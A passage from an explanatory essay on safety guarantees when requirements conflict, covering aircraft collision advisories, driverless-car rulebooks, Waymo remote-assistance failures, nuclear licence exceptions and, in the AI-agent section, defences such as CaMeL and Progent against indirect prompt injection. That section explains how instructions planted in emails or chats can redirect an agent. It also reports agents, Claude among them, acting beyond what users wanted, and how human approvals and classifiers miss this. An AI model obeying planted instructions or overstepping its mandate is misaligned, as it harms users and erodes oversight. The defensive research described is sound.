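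Even the assumption that TCAS is working does not hold for every flight. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 European airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6% reported flying in a mode that gives traffic alerts but no advisories, and 1.4% flew without TCAS operating.

The precedence rule removed the choice the Tupolev's crew had to make between the controller and TCAS. Pilots still have to carry out the advisory, and the proof holds only if their behaviour stays within assumed bounds. The guarantee is therefore conditional, like the one Li and colleagues gave for a driver who takes over in time. The compliance rates don't measure how often pilots still obey a controller instead of an advisory, because neither study recorded the reasons for non-compliance, and the American data don't include controllers' instructions.

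50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist* reports that Airbus equipped the A380 and A350 to follow advisories automatically, partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. Engineers can test the delay and acceleration of the response as properties of a machine while the automatic system is in control. But if the pilot can still disconnect it, as the exceptions for terrain and stalls seem to require, the proof also has to assume that the pilot doesn't do so at the wrong moment.

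## Driverless cars that rank their rules and ask remote staff

Airline pilots can apply a priority rule in flight, but a driverless taxi has nobody on board to do so. Its designers have to build the rule into the software beforehand or let the car contact remote staff. Researchers have worked out exact methods for building in the rule. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, also lets its cars contact remote staff, and has had trouble with this in San Francisco and Austin.

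### Breaking the least important rule

Suppose a broken-down van blocks a car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one. The car must not hit anything, must reach its destination and must not cross the line. No route meets all three requirements, so a planner that accepts only routes meeting every requirement would report failure.

Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, gave planners a way to continue. Engineers write each requirement φᵢ in linear temporal logic (LTL) and attach a reward to it. The planner then looks for the route τ with the highest total reward,

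Rew(τ) = Σ rew(φᵢ), summed over the requirements that τ satisfies.

To illustrate with invented rewards, suppose avoiding a collision is worth 10, reaching the destination 3 and staying behind the line 1. Waiting behind the van scores 11, ramming it out of the way scores 4, and crossing the line while the oncoming lane is clear scores 13, so the car crosses. If oncoming traffic makes crossing impossible, the car waits.

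When rewards are added up, several less important requirements can outweigh the one against collisions. Suppose the engineers add two more requirements, to arrive on time and to avoid holding up traffic, each worth 4. When the oncoming lane is full, waiting still earns 11, but ramming the van now earns 12. The engineers can prevent this by making the reward for avoiding a collision larger than all the others combined.

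The algorithm finds the best route without trying every combination of requirements. But its model is deterministic, meaning that each action has one known result, so the proof that a route is the best available doesn't cover unexpected events, such as a van driver opening a door. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a survey, explains that researchers accept planned violations because it is generally infeasible to guarantee that a system will satisfy every rule under all conditions.

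### Rulebooks and unranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, replaced the rewards with a ranking of rules in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule r assigns every possible course of events x a number r(x), where 0 means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation. For example, a speed-limit rule could count the seconds that the car spends above the limit, so a car that has to break the rule will break it as briefly as possible.

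A rulebook is a ranked set of such rules. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less. This removes the hazard of adding up rewards, because no number of lower-ranked rules can outweigh a higher one.

The ranking is a preorder, which means that it may leave some pairs of rules unranked. One of Censi and colleagues' examples works like this if the van leaves just enough room to squeeze past:

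| Option | Blocked? | Crosses the line? | Too close to the van? | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind the van | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook in this example ranks getting past the obstacle highest and path length lowest, and it doesn't rank staying in the lane against keeping clear of the van. Paths b, c and d all get past the obstacle, so they are better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b and c each break a rule that the other obeys, so neither is better under the rulebook, and the car still has to take one of them.

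Censi and colleagues consider this a strength, since it leaves developers free to settle details that don't matter to whoever wrote the rulebook. If developers rank lane-keeping higher, the car squeezes past, and if they rank clearance higher, it crosses the line. Censi and colleagues prove that adding such a priority never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. The same is true of adding a new rule at the bottom or combining rules of equal rank into a single score. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the ranking and let manufacturers complete it.

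Completing such a ranking could take a lot of work. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups, or roughly 17 per group. Rules of equal rank also leave options that nobody can compare until someone combines those rules.

The remaining options are a little like a permitted list, because a person could choose between b and c without overturning anything the rulebook had settled. However, every option on a verified list satisfies a core specification, whereas rulebooks use "no concept of infeasibility". If every possible outcome is catastrophic, the car takes the least catastrophic one. A proof could show that no available option was better than the car's choice, but not that any particular rule would hold. The driving example by Dalrymple and colleagues also uses a rulebook, and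 it needs a separate backup to provide that assurance.

A complete ranking can also have uncomfortable results. In one test, Censi and colleagues gave the planner false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were slowly approaching. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 13 metres to stop. With one rule against all collisions, the best plan was to swerve into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before impact. They then ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others. The best plan was now to stay in the lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, with the car moving faster at impact.

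The second ranking accepts a harder crash to avoid being at fault. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set priorities like this one after informed public discussion. They caution that their examples are simplified and don't show nuTonomy's exact specification. NuTonomy's code at the time contained about 15 rules.

### Keeping a way to stop

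A ranking tells the car which plan is best, but other road users may not behave as the plan expects. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with this by checking each plan while the car is driving:

1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable route, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier works out every place that the others could legally reach.
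3. It finds the last moment on the route at which the car could still avoid a collision, whichever of these legal moves the others make.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that brakes or swerves and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely.

The car may follow the new plan only if the last two steps succeed. Otherwise it keeps following the previous plan, including its fail-safe ending. A car that starts at a standstill therefore always has a safe plan to follow, as with recursive feasibility.

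The check depends partly on the distance to the vehicle in front. Let v be the car's speed, a its maximum braking and δ its reaction time, and let v_b and a_b be the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle in front. If that vehicle can brake at least as hard as the car, the minimum distance for avoiding a collision by braking is

v²/(2a) − v_b²/(2a_b) + vδ.

A car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 18.6 metres to stop behind the stationary van. If the van were moving at 10 metres per second and could brake equally hard, 12.3 metres would be enough. A car that gets closer than the required distance needs a verified way to swerve.

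Pek and Althoff tested the method on a BMW, in some cases by generating random steering and acceleration inputs. The proof doesn't depend on where the proposed route comes from, so in principle a route suggested by a remote person could go through the same check. But the proof assumes that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. It also doesn't rule out collisions that others cause by breaking traffic rules, although the prediction can adjust to individual drivers who break them.

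### When stopping is the problem

Fail-safe trajectories often resolve a conflict by giving up progress. This is reasonable as long as the car can stop somewhere harmless, and Pek and Althoff's example of a safe state is a standstill "in dedicated areas". A car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger, and one that stops across the exit of a fire station may delay a fire engine without touching it, a harm that a proof about collisions would not cover.

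Engineers could require every fail-safe trajectory to end outside such places. Before entering a junction, the car would have to verify that it could leave on the other side, as human drivers should. In heavy traffic, it might have to wait a long time.

Police may also need a car to move from a place where it would normally be safe. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes an officer who moved a Waymo manually. He took about 30 seconds to get into the car, then nearly a minute, while communicating with Waymo, to disengage the automated system and drive to a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode lasted less than three minutes. Even a delay that short could be too long for an ambulance waiting behind the car.

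### What remote staff can tell a Waymo

Robotaxi companies do not claim a full formal proof that their cars are safe. Waymo instead cites its safety record over more than 100 million miles of autonomous driving. But its remote assistance resembles parts of the formal designs.

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains that a car can ask a remote agent a question. The agent sees live video from the car's cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. If traffic cones stand in an odd pattern, for example, the car may ask which lane they close. The agent can also tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complicated cases, propose a path. The car keeps driving itself, using its own sensors, and may stop despite the agent's advice.

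The questions Waymo's cars ask remote staff are often multiple choice, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*. The choices look like a list of permitted answers, but Waymo doesn't say in its accounts that anyone has verified the result of each one. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says the car "can decide to use or reject" the advice.

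Other companies describe similar checks. In letters released by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, Motional says its car normally stops and proposes a plan, which the agent approves or replaces. The car then checks its surroundings again and doesn't proceed if, for instance, something is in the way. Nuro says its system is designed to override any remote input that could create a risk.

Motional's letter also shows how decisions can move from people to software. In 2022, about 90% of the company's remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, a category that might include the van in the earlier example. That share has since fallen to about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how often its cars request help overall.

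One can't estimate how often human errors cause failures without knowing how often the cars ask remote staff. But all seven companies covered by *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, refused to disclose that figure. The report also found that Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which is closer to the handover that Li and colleagues studied.

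Waymo insists that its agents do not drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one special case, in which only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped vehicle. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the distinction between advising and driving in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*. He argues that supplying a single additional input can make someone a driver. On his view, a Waymo might count as a human-supervised car for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help.

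A safety guarantee depends less on the remote agent's legal title than on whether a wrong answer from the agent can make the car do something unsafe. If it can, the proof has to include the agent.

### Thousands of dark traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

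Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask an agent to confirm that this is the safest choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

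Such a backlog can form suddenly. Waymo said in February 2026 that it had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so that the agents can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks one question an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and the agents can easily keep up. If every car asks four an hour, 200 arrive each minute and the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait more than four minutes. The handling time and request rates are invented, and the real outage affected only one city, but a backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than agents can answer them.

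The average error rate of remote staff doesn't measure the risk of delay, because every answer could be correct and still arrive too late. A power cut makes many cars need help at once, so a company can't set its staffing by assuming that requests are independent.

A design with a deadline and a verified default action should cope better, since its proof already covers the case where nobody replies. But the default has to be safe when many cars take it together. Dozens of cars waiting at junctions can block a district, even though one causes little trouble. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. It warned that this may be difficult if the company treats each car as independent. A proof for a single car has the same weakness if it treats the rest of the fleet as ordinary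 traffic, so engineers would need to verify the default for the whole fleet.

The requirements in San Francisco weren't clearly jointly infeasible. The four-way-stop rule already covered the situation, and Waymo had added the confirmations as a precaution during its early deployment. Waymo then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which moved more of the decision into rules set beforehand. This reduces the load on agents, but it also removes a check on cases where the car has misunderstood the junction.

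In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman says regulators should require some sort of proof that robotaxis will handle an earthquake properly. An earthquake could cut communications as well as power. According to Markey's report, several companies often design their cars to enter a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping at the roadside, when they can't contact an agent in time. As the report points out, this assumes the car can pull over without the agent's help. This design also assumes there is room at the roadside, which may not be true if a whole fleet loses its connection at once.

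### A wrong answer about a school bus

The second episode involved a single question. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended, so Texas law required drivers to remain stopped. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account of what happened next.

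Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed, and the agent replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

The agent didn't decide that the school-bus rule should yield to some other requirement. Nor was there any need for such a decision, because the car could have obeyed the law by waiting. The agent supplied a false fact, and the rule then appeared not to apply. In the notation of the mine example, the rule is roughly

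□(bus signals active → ○ car stopped).

The agent's answer changed "bus signals active" from uncertain to false. Given that input, a controller could have followed this formula perfectly and still broken the law.

Every company told Markey's office that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A check for obstacles can reject a path that runs into another car, but it is much less useful when remote staff give a false answer about a signal, because the road ahead may be clear and the car requested help because it was unsure.

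Neither of the report's other possible explanations, that the agent lacked a US driver's licence or received outdated video, seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work overseas. Waymo says the median delay for its US centres is about 150 milliseconds. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

Remote staff can't have caused all of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began an inquiry in October 2025. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the agency acted on a media report about a car in Atlanta. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall in December, by which time Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the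 start of the school year. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles.

Waymo said it had finished installing the update in November, before the wrong answer in January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another illegal pass in Austin on 25 March. NHTSA has since opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the update worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established what caused these incidents or how many involved remote staff.

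A permitted list protects against false answers only if the engineers verify it assuming that any answer may be false. The school-bus question would fail that test, because answering "No" while the signals are active would directly cause a violation. Engineers could instead have the car keep waiting after a "Yes" but accept a "No" only if its sensors also show that the signals are off. If the car and the agent each missed an active signal once in 100 times, and their errors were independent, both would miss it once in 10,000. But their errors may well not be independent, because the agent sees the signal through the car's cameras. The stricter rule would also leave the car stuck behind a bus with a jammed stop arm until someone came to move it.

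The same problem can occur in a real conflict between requirements. If the mine's controller asks the foreman whether a methane reading is genuine, and he wrongly says no, the gas requirement no longer seems to forbid running the pump. His answer has the same effect as suspending that requirement, but the controller would not record a conflict or any requirement being suspended. A factual question therefore needs the same verification as a choice between requirements whenever its answer can decide whether a requirement applies.

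## AI agents that ask the user when a security policy blocks them

A robotaxi's questions go to remote staff who work for the company that runs it, whereas an AI agent usually asks the person who gave it the task and wants the task finished. Such an agent combines a large language model (LLM) with tools for actions like reading email or paying a bill. An LLM receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can plant an instruction in an email or web page that the agent will read. Some developers guard against this attack, called indirect prompt injection, with a policy that blocks certain tool calls.

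The policy can make an honest task impossible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, give the example of an agent that has to do ten jobs listed in an email, each of which requires a consequential action. This produces two requirements:

- R₁: the agent completes all ten jobs.
- R₂: □(consequential action → the agent chose it using trusted information only).

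The email counts as untrusted because an attacker could have written or altered it. The agent can't learn what the jobs are without reading the email, so no plan satisfies both requirements. The agent can stop, which gives up R₁, or ask the user for an exception to R₂.

### How CaMeL checks a tool call

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a defence from Google DeepMind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, extend the system and describe how it works:

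1. A privileged LLM turns the user's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see any untrusted content.
2. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted content and extracts the details that the plan needs. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

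Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, have the quarantined LLM find Bob's email address there, and email him a meeting time. An instruction planted in the channel can't add a step to this plan, because the privileged LLM never reads the channel, but it could still change the address that the quarantined LLM extracts. A policy that allows messages only to trusted recipients therefore blocks the email, even when the address is correct, because the label on the address records only where it came from.

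### What one approval does to the guarantee

According to Kolluri and colleagues, systems of this kind guarantee that every tool call either satisfies the policy or is blocked, and a developer can let a person approve blocked calls. Let π(c) = 1 mean that the policy allows call c. Without exceptions, the guarantee is

for every executed call c, π(c) = 1,

whatever the untrusted data contain. This assumes that the labels and the policy are right and that the user, the planning LLM and the tools are trustworthy. It doesn't cover a planner that misunderstands the request or makes something up. If the user may approve blocked calls, the guarantee becomes

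for every executed call c, π(c) = 1 or the user approved c.

Engineers could still prove this weaker statement, but it would not establish whether the approved calls are safe. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack succeeds in one of their benchmarks, partly because they assume that a human would review and stop any consequential call that an injection had caused. Their guarantee is conditional, like the one that depends on a driver taking over in time.

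One approval can cover a single action or many, depending on what the user approves. Prudentia, the agent designed by Kolluri and colleagues, can ask the user to approve a single call or to endorse the email, which changes the email's label from untrusted to trusted. The ten jobs would take ten approvals but only one endorsement. After the endorsement, the policy allows all ten actions, so a log would show no violations. But the guarantee now depends on the user having read the email properly, because any planted sentence in it also counts as trusted. Similarly, the wrong answer about the Austin school bus changed a fact that the rule relied on, but not the rule itself.

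Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users relabel private data as public in the same way. They argue that whether to release private information depends heavily on the situation, so the user should judge each call separately.

Even without exceptions, CaMeL's guarantee is less formal than a verified controller's. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the CaMeL paper lists this lack of formality as a limitation. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as dynamic typing, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions and found none with a proof that its enforcement is correct.

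### How often the policy blocks honest work

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for these defences, simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. It plants malicious instructions in the data that the agent reads, then measures how many of the user's tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Kolluri and colleagues, however, describe a drop of up to 30% in task completion for defences of this type.

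They also argue that such comparisons are unfair. Researchers usually test the protected agent without human help, but compare it with an unprotected agent whose every action goes ahead as if someone had approved it. The policy can lead to failed tasks or, if the agent may ask, to questions for the user.

Nikolaou and colleagues give a rough idea of how often security policies block legitimate work. Using Claude Haiku 4.5, they ran CaMeL and their extension of it on 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. Both systems blocked the same 17 tasks, or about one in six. These included 6 of the 16 banking tasks but none of the 20 travel tasks.

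Better planning can prevent some of these conflicts, as pumping the mine early does, but not those where the task itself depends on untrusted content. Earlier systems don't give the planner the policy, so it may read untrusted text it doesn't need and then have its next action blocked. Prudentia gives the planner the policy and requires it to justify opening untrusted data. With OpenAI's o4-mini model, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 36.8 for a similar system called FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

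### Checking that the agent asks

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a whole plan before the agent runs any of it. It translates the plan into a finite model of the possible sequences of steps, and a model checker searches these for one that breaks a rule. One of the rules concerns an agent that handles security alerts. It may isolate a computer from the network, block an address or disable an account only after requesting approval from the incident response team:

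AG(strong action → approval requested earlier),

where AG means "in every state on every path". In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This was the expected result, because Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL's call-by-call checks can't easily express.

The formula requires the agent to ask for approval, but not to receive it. Unless the approval tool stops the plan after a refusal, a plan could isolate the computer anyway and still satisfy the rule. Requiring approval would fix this but create a new conflict with another of the seven rules, which requires the agent to eventually isolate the computer. If the team refuses, no plan can obey both rules. The designers would have to decide beforehand whether a refusal cancels the duty to isolate.

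### Limiting the exceptions beforehand

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the policy change during a task but control how it changes. A policy P is a list of rules that allow or forbid tool calls with particular arguments, and A(P) is the set of calls it allows. An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. For each proposed policy P′, a solver for logical formulas checks whether

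A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The system automatically applies policy updates that only remove permissions. Updates that add any permission need approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of allowed calls can therefore never grow between approvals, even if an attacker has misled the LLM that writes the updates.

In one example, the user asks the agent to carry out the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the LLM proposes letting the agent read emails and post to Slack, which requires the user's approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the LLM restricts posting to that name, and the restriction takes effect without approval. If a planted instruction then leads the LLM to propose sending email to a stranger, the solver detects the wider permission and the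 system asks the user again.

A Progent user can widen the policy, and the new permission covers every call that fits the rule until a later update narrows it. Organisations, developers and users can also write generic policies that stay fixed during the task. If a generic policy forbids a call, no update can allow it, so these prohibitions can serve as a core specification. However, they protect only against calls that somebody thought to forbid. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy never allows more than the generic one, but this doesn't follow from their algorithm. The algorithm passes any call that no generic rule mentions to the task's own policy, which may allow it.

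Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user in their main tests by automatically approving every expansion. The share of successful attacks on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The theorem can't explain this result, because it gives no protection when every expansion is approved. The LLM presumably proposed few harmful permissions. When a person reviewed the first policy and each expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a user who approves the wrong expansion can still undermine the guarantee.

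*Faramesh* (2026) describes a stricter way to handle approvals. Its policy permits, denies or defers each action, and people are involved only in deferred actions. When someone approves an action, the system records the approval as a new fact and evaluates the action again under the same policy, so other rules can still block it. If the policy defers only actions that preserve the core specification, the user is choosing from something like a permitted list, and the proof can cover every answer. Faramesh doesn't itself ensure that a policy meets this condition.

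Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a commercial version of machine-checked permissions. Its gateway sits between an agent and the agent's tools and blocks every call that no policy allows. Developers write the policies in Cedar, an open-source language suited to automated analysis. AWS says it can warn developers before a policy takes effect if the policy is too permissive or too restrictive, or if it contains a condition that can never be met. An exception written into the policy can therefore be checked automatically, unlike one that a user grants by clicking on a prompt.

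AWS has also built Dogwood, a separate language that accepts any valid Cedar policy and adds rules about the order of events, such as requiring approval before payment. According to InfoQ (2026), policies that use these rules cannot be checked with Cedar's formal analysis.

### What an approval rate shows

All these designs depend on somebody judging the exceptions well. The most evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and attributes their inattention to "approval fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they don't approve everything they see, though plans may need changing more often than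 commands do.

An approval rate on its own reveals little about the quality of the decisions. Suppose that 1% of requests are dangerous. A user who rejects all of these and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of requests. So does a user who approves every dangerous request and rejects 3% of the safe ones. To tell the two users apart, someone has to know which requests were dangerous.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, an approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. This supports a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as the number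 of requests in a session grows. But most testers failed to reject the command even early on, so asking less often would probably not solve the problem.

Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose, but they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. They also saw routine prompts, not warnings that a policy had found a violation. People might catch more attacks if they saw a rare warning that showed where a suspicious address came from, but the result still fits poorly with Kolluri and colleagues' assumption that a human would stop every injected action.

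Kolluri and colleagues themselves warn of "confirmation fatigue" and recommend prompts that show the origin of the data. Many current prompts are less helpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Careless approval is also harder to notice than the overload of Waymo's staff, which left cars visibly stopped, because the record of an approval looks the same whether or not the user read the prompt.

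This makes it risky to turn past approvals into permanent permissions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle permission requests. They conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest. It recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, and testing reviewers with planted errors that the system blocks before they take effect.

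### Replacing the user's judgement

Anthropic responded by having an LLM classifier make most of the decisions. In the same test, this "auto mode" blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't clearly permit overwriting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode had a lower error rate than users in this test, but it doesn't provide a proof.

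Users could also set rules in advance and avoid most of the prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

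The people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the excessive ones, far more than Anthropic's testers did. They had only 18 decisions to make, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so they probably had more reason to stay alert. The group with standing rules saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was running. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show why people approved more when they had written the rules themselves.

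It does suggest that giving users a way to limit their later decisions isn't enough, because many will choose to keep those decisions open. An organisation could impose the limits instead, as Progent's generic policies allow. But it might then forbid one of the ten jobs in the user's email, with nobody available to make an exception.

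## Nuclear licences and the theory of how much discretion to leave

US nuclear plants once had the same difficulty. If a crew could protect the public only by breaking the plant's licence, nobody had legal authority to make an exception. In 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added an emergency clause that lets the crew break the licence's rules when following them would be more dangerous. Even with this clause, nuclear power is one of the models for guaranteed safe AI. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop quantitative guarantees for AI like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

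### When a plant may break its licence

A plant's licence comes with conditions and technical specifications, which set operating limits and list the steps a crew must take when equipment fails. Section 50.54(x) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, available online through eCFR, lets the licence holder take reasonable action that departs from them if:

- there is an emergency;
- the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety;
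- no action that follows the licence and gives "adequate or equivalent protection" is immediately apparent.

Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand. At a reactor that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. Paragraph (z) requires the company to notify the NRC immediately of any event listed elsewhere in the regulations.

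The last condition is close to joint infeasibility, but easier to meet. Let C be the set of actions that follow the licence and P the set that adequately protect the public. The requirements are jointly infeasible if C ∩ P is empty. The clause can apply even if the sets overlap, as long as the crew can't immediately see an action in both. This makes sense in an emergency, when nobody has time to prove that a set is empty. But a crew may then legally break a rule it could have kept while protecting the public, because nobody thought of such an action in time.

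Paragraph (dd) also lets the company depart from its licence to meet national security objectives during a national security emergency, which Congress or the president must establish. Paragraph (y) doesn't require a senior operator to approve this departure. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* repeats the ordinary safety exception in Part 53, a separate set of rules for commercial nuclear plants. Those rules are stricter about routine operation, and allow a plant to adjust its output to follow demand only if an automatic system or a qualified operator can immediately refuse demands that could threaten safety.

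### Why the NRC added the exception

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the problem. The plant had accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to force water into the reactor. According to NRC (1982), operators had to isolate the accumulators while the cooling system was still under substantial pressure, to keep nitrogen out of the core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, so the technical specifications prohibited doing so.

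The NRC expected other conflicts too. After several equipment failures, or two accidents at once, a plant's emergency procedures might contradict one another or not apply. A routine test could also fall due during an emergency and tie up crew or equipment needed for the response. Companies were understandably reluctant to break their licences, and the NRC concluded that absolute compliance could prevent effective action.

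*Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982) records that the commissioners voted 5–0 in July to publish a proposed rule. A review of the accident had recommended that the most senior company and NRC staff available agree to any departure. The NRC decided not to require its own staff's agreement, arguing that this would amount to amending the licence without the proper procedure and would shift responsibility for safety from the company to the regulator. NRC staff at the plant might also not be qualified to judge the action.

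The proposal relied on later review instead. Companies would report departures from the rules by telephone, before acting if time allowed. The NRC expected departures to be rare. It would review each one and might ask for a written explanation. It accepted that it might disagree with a company's judgement, but would take enforcement action only if the company had acted unreasonably in the circumstances. It also admitted that the proposal gave little guidance on when companies could depart from the rules and set no standards for enforcement, and it asked for comments on both.

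One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior reactor operator to make the decision, because he understood that ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons for the technical specifications. The final rule requires approval by at least a senior operator. But NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft published for comment, explains that the decision passes to more senior company staff if they are available. They need neither a senior operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement, so the person who decides may lack the training Gilinsky wanted. A plant can choose to require that the senior operator and the more senior staff member both agree.

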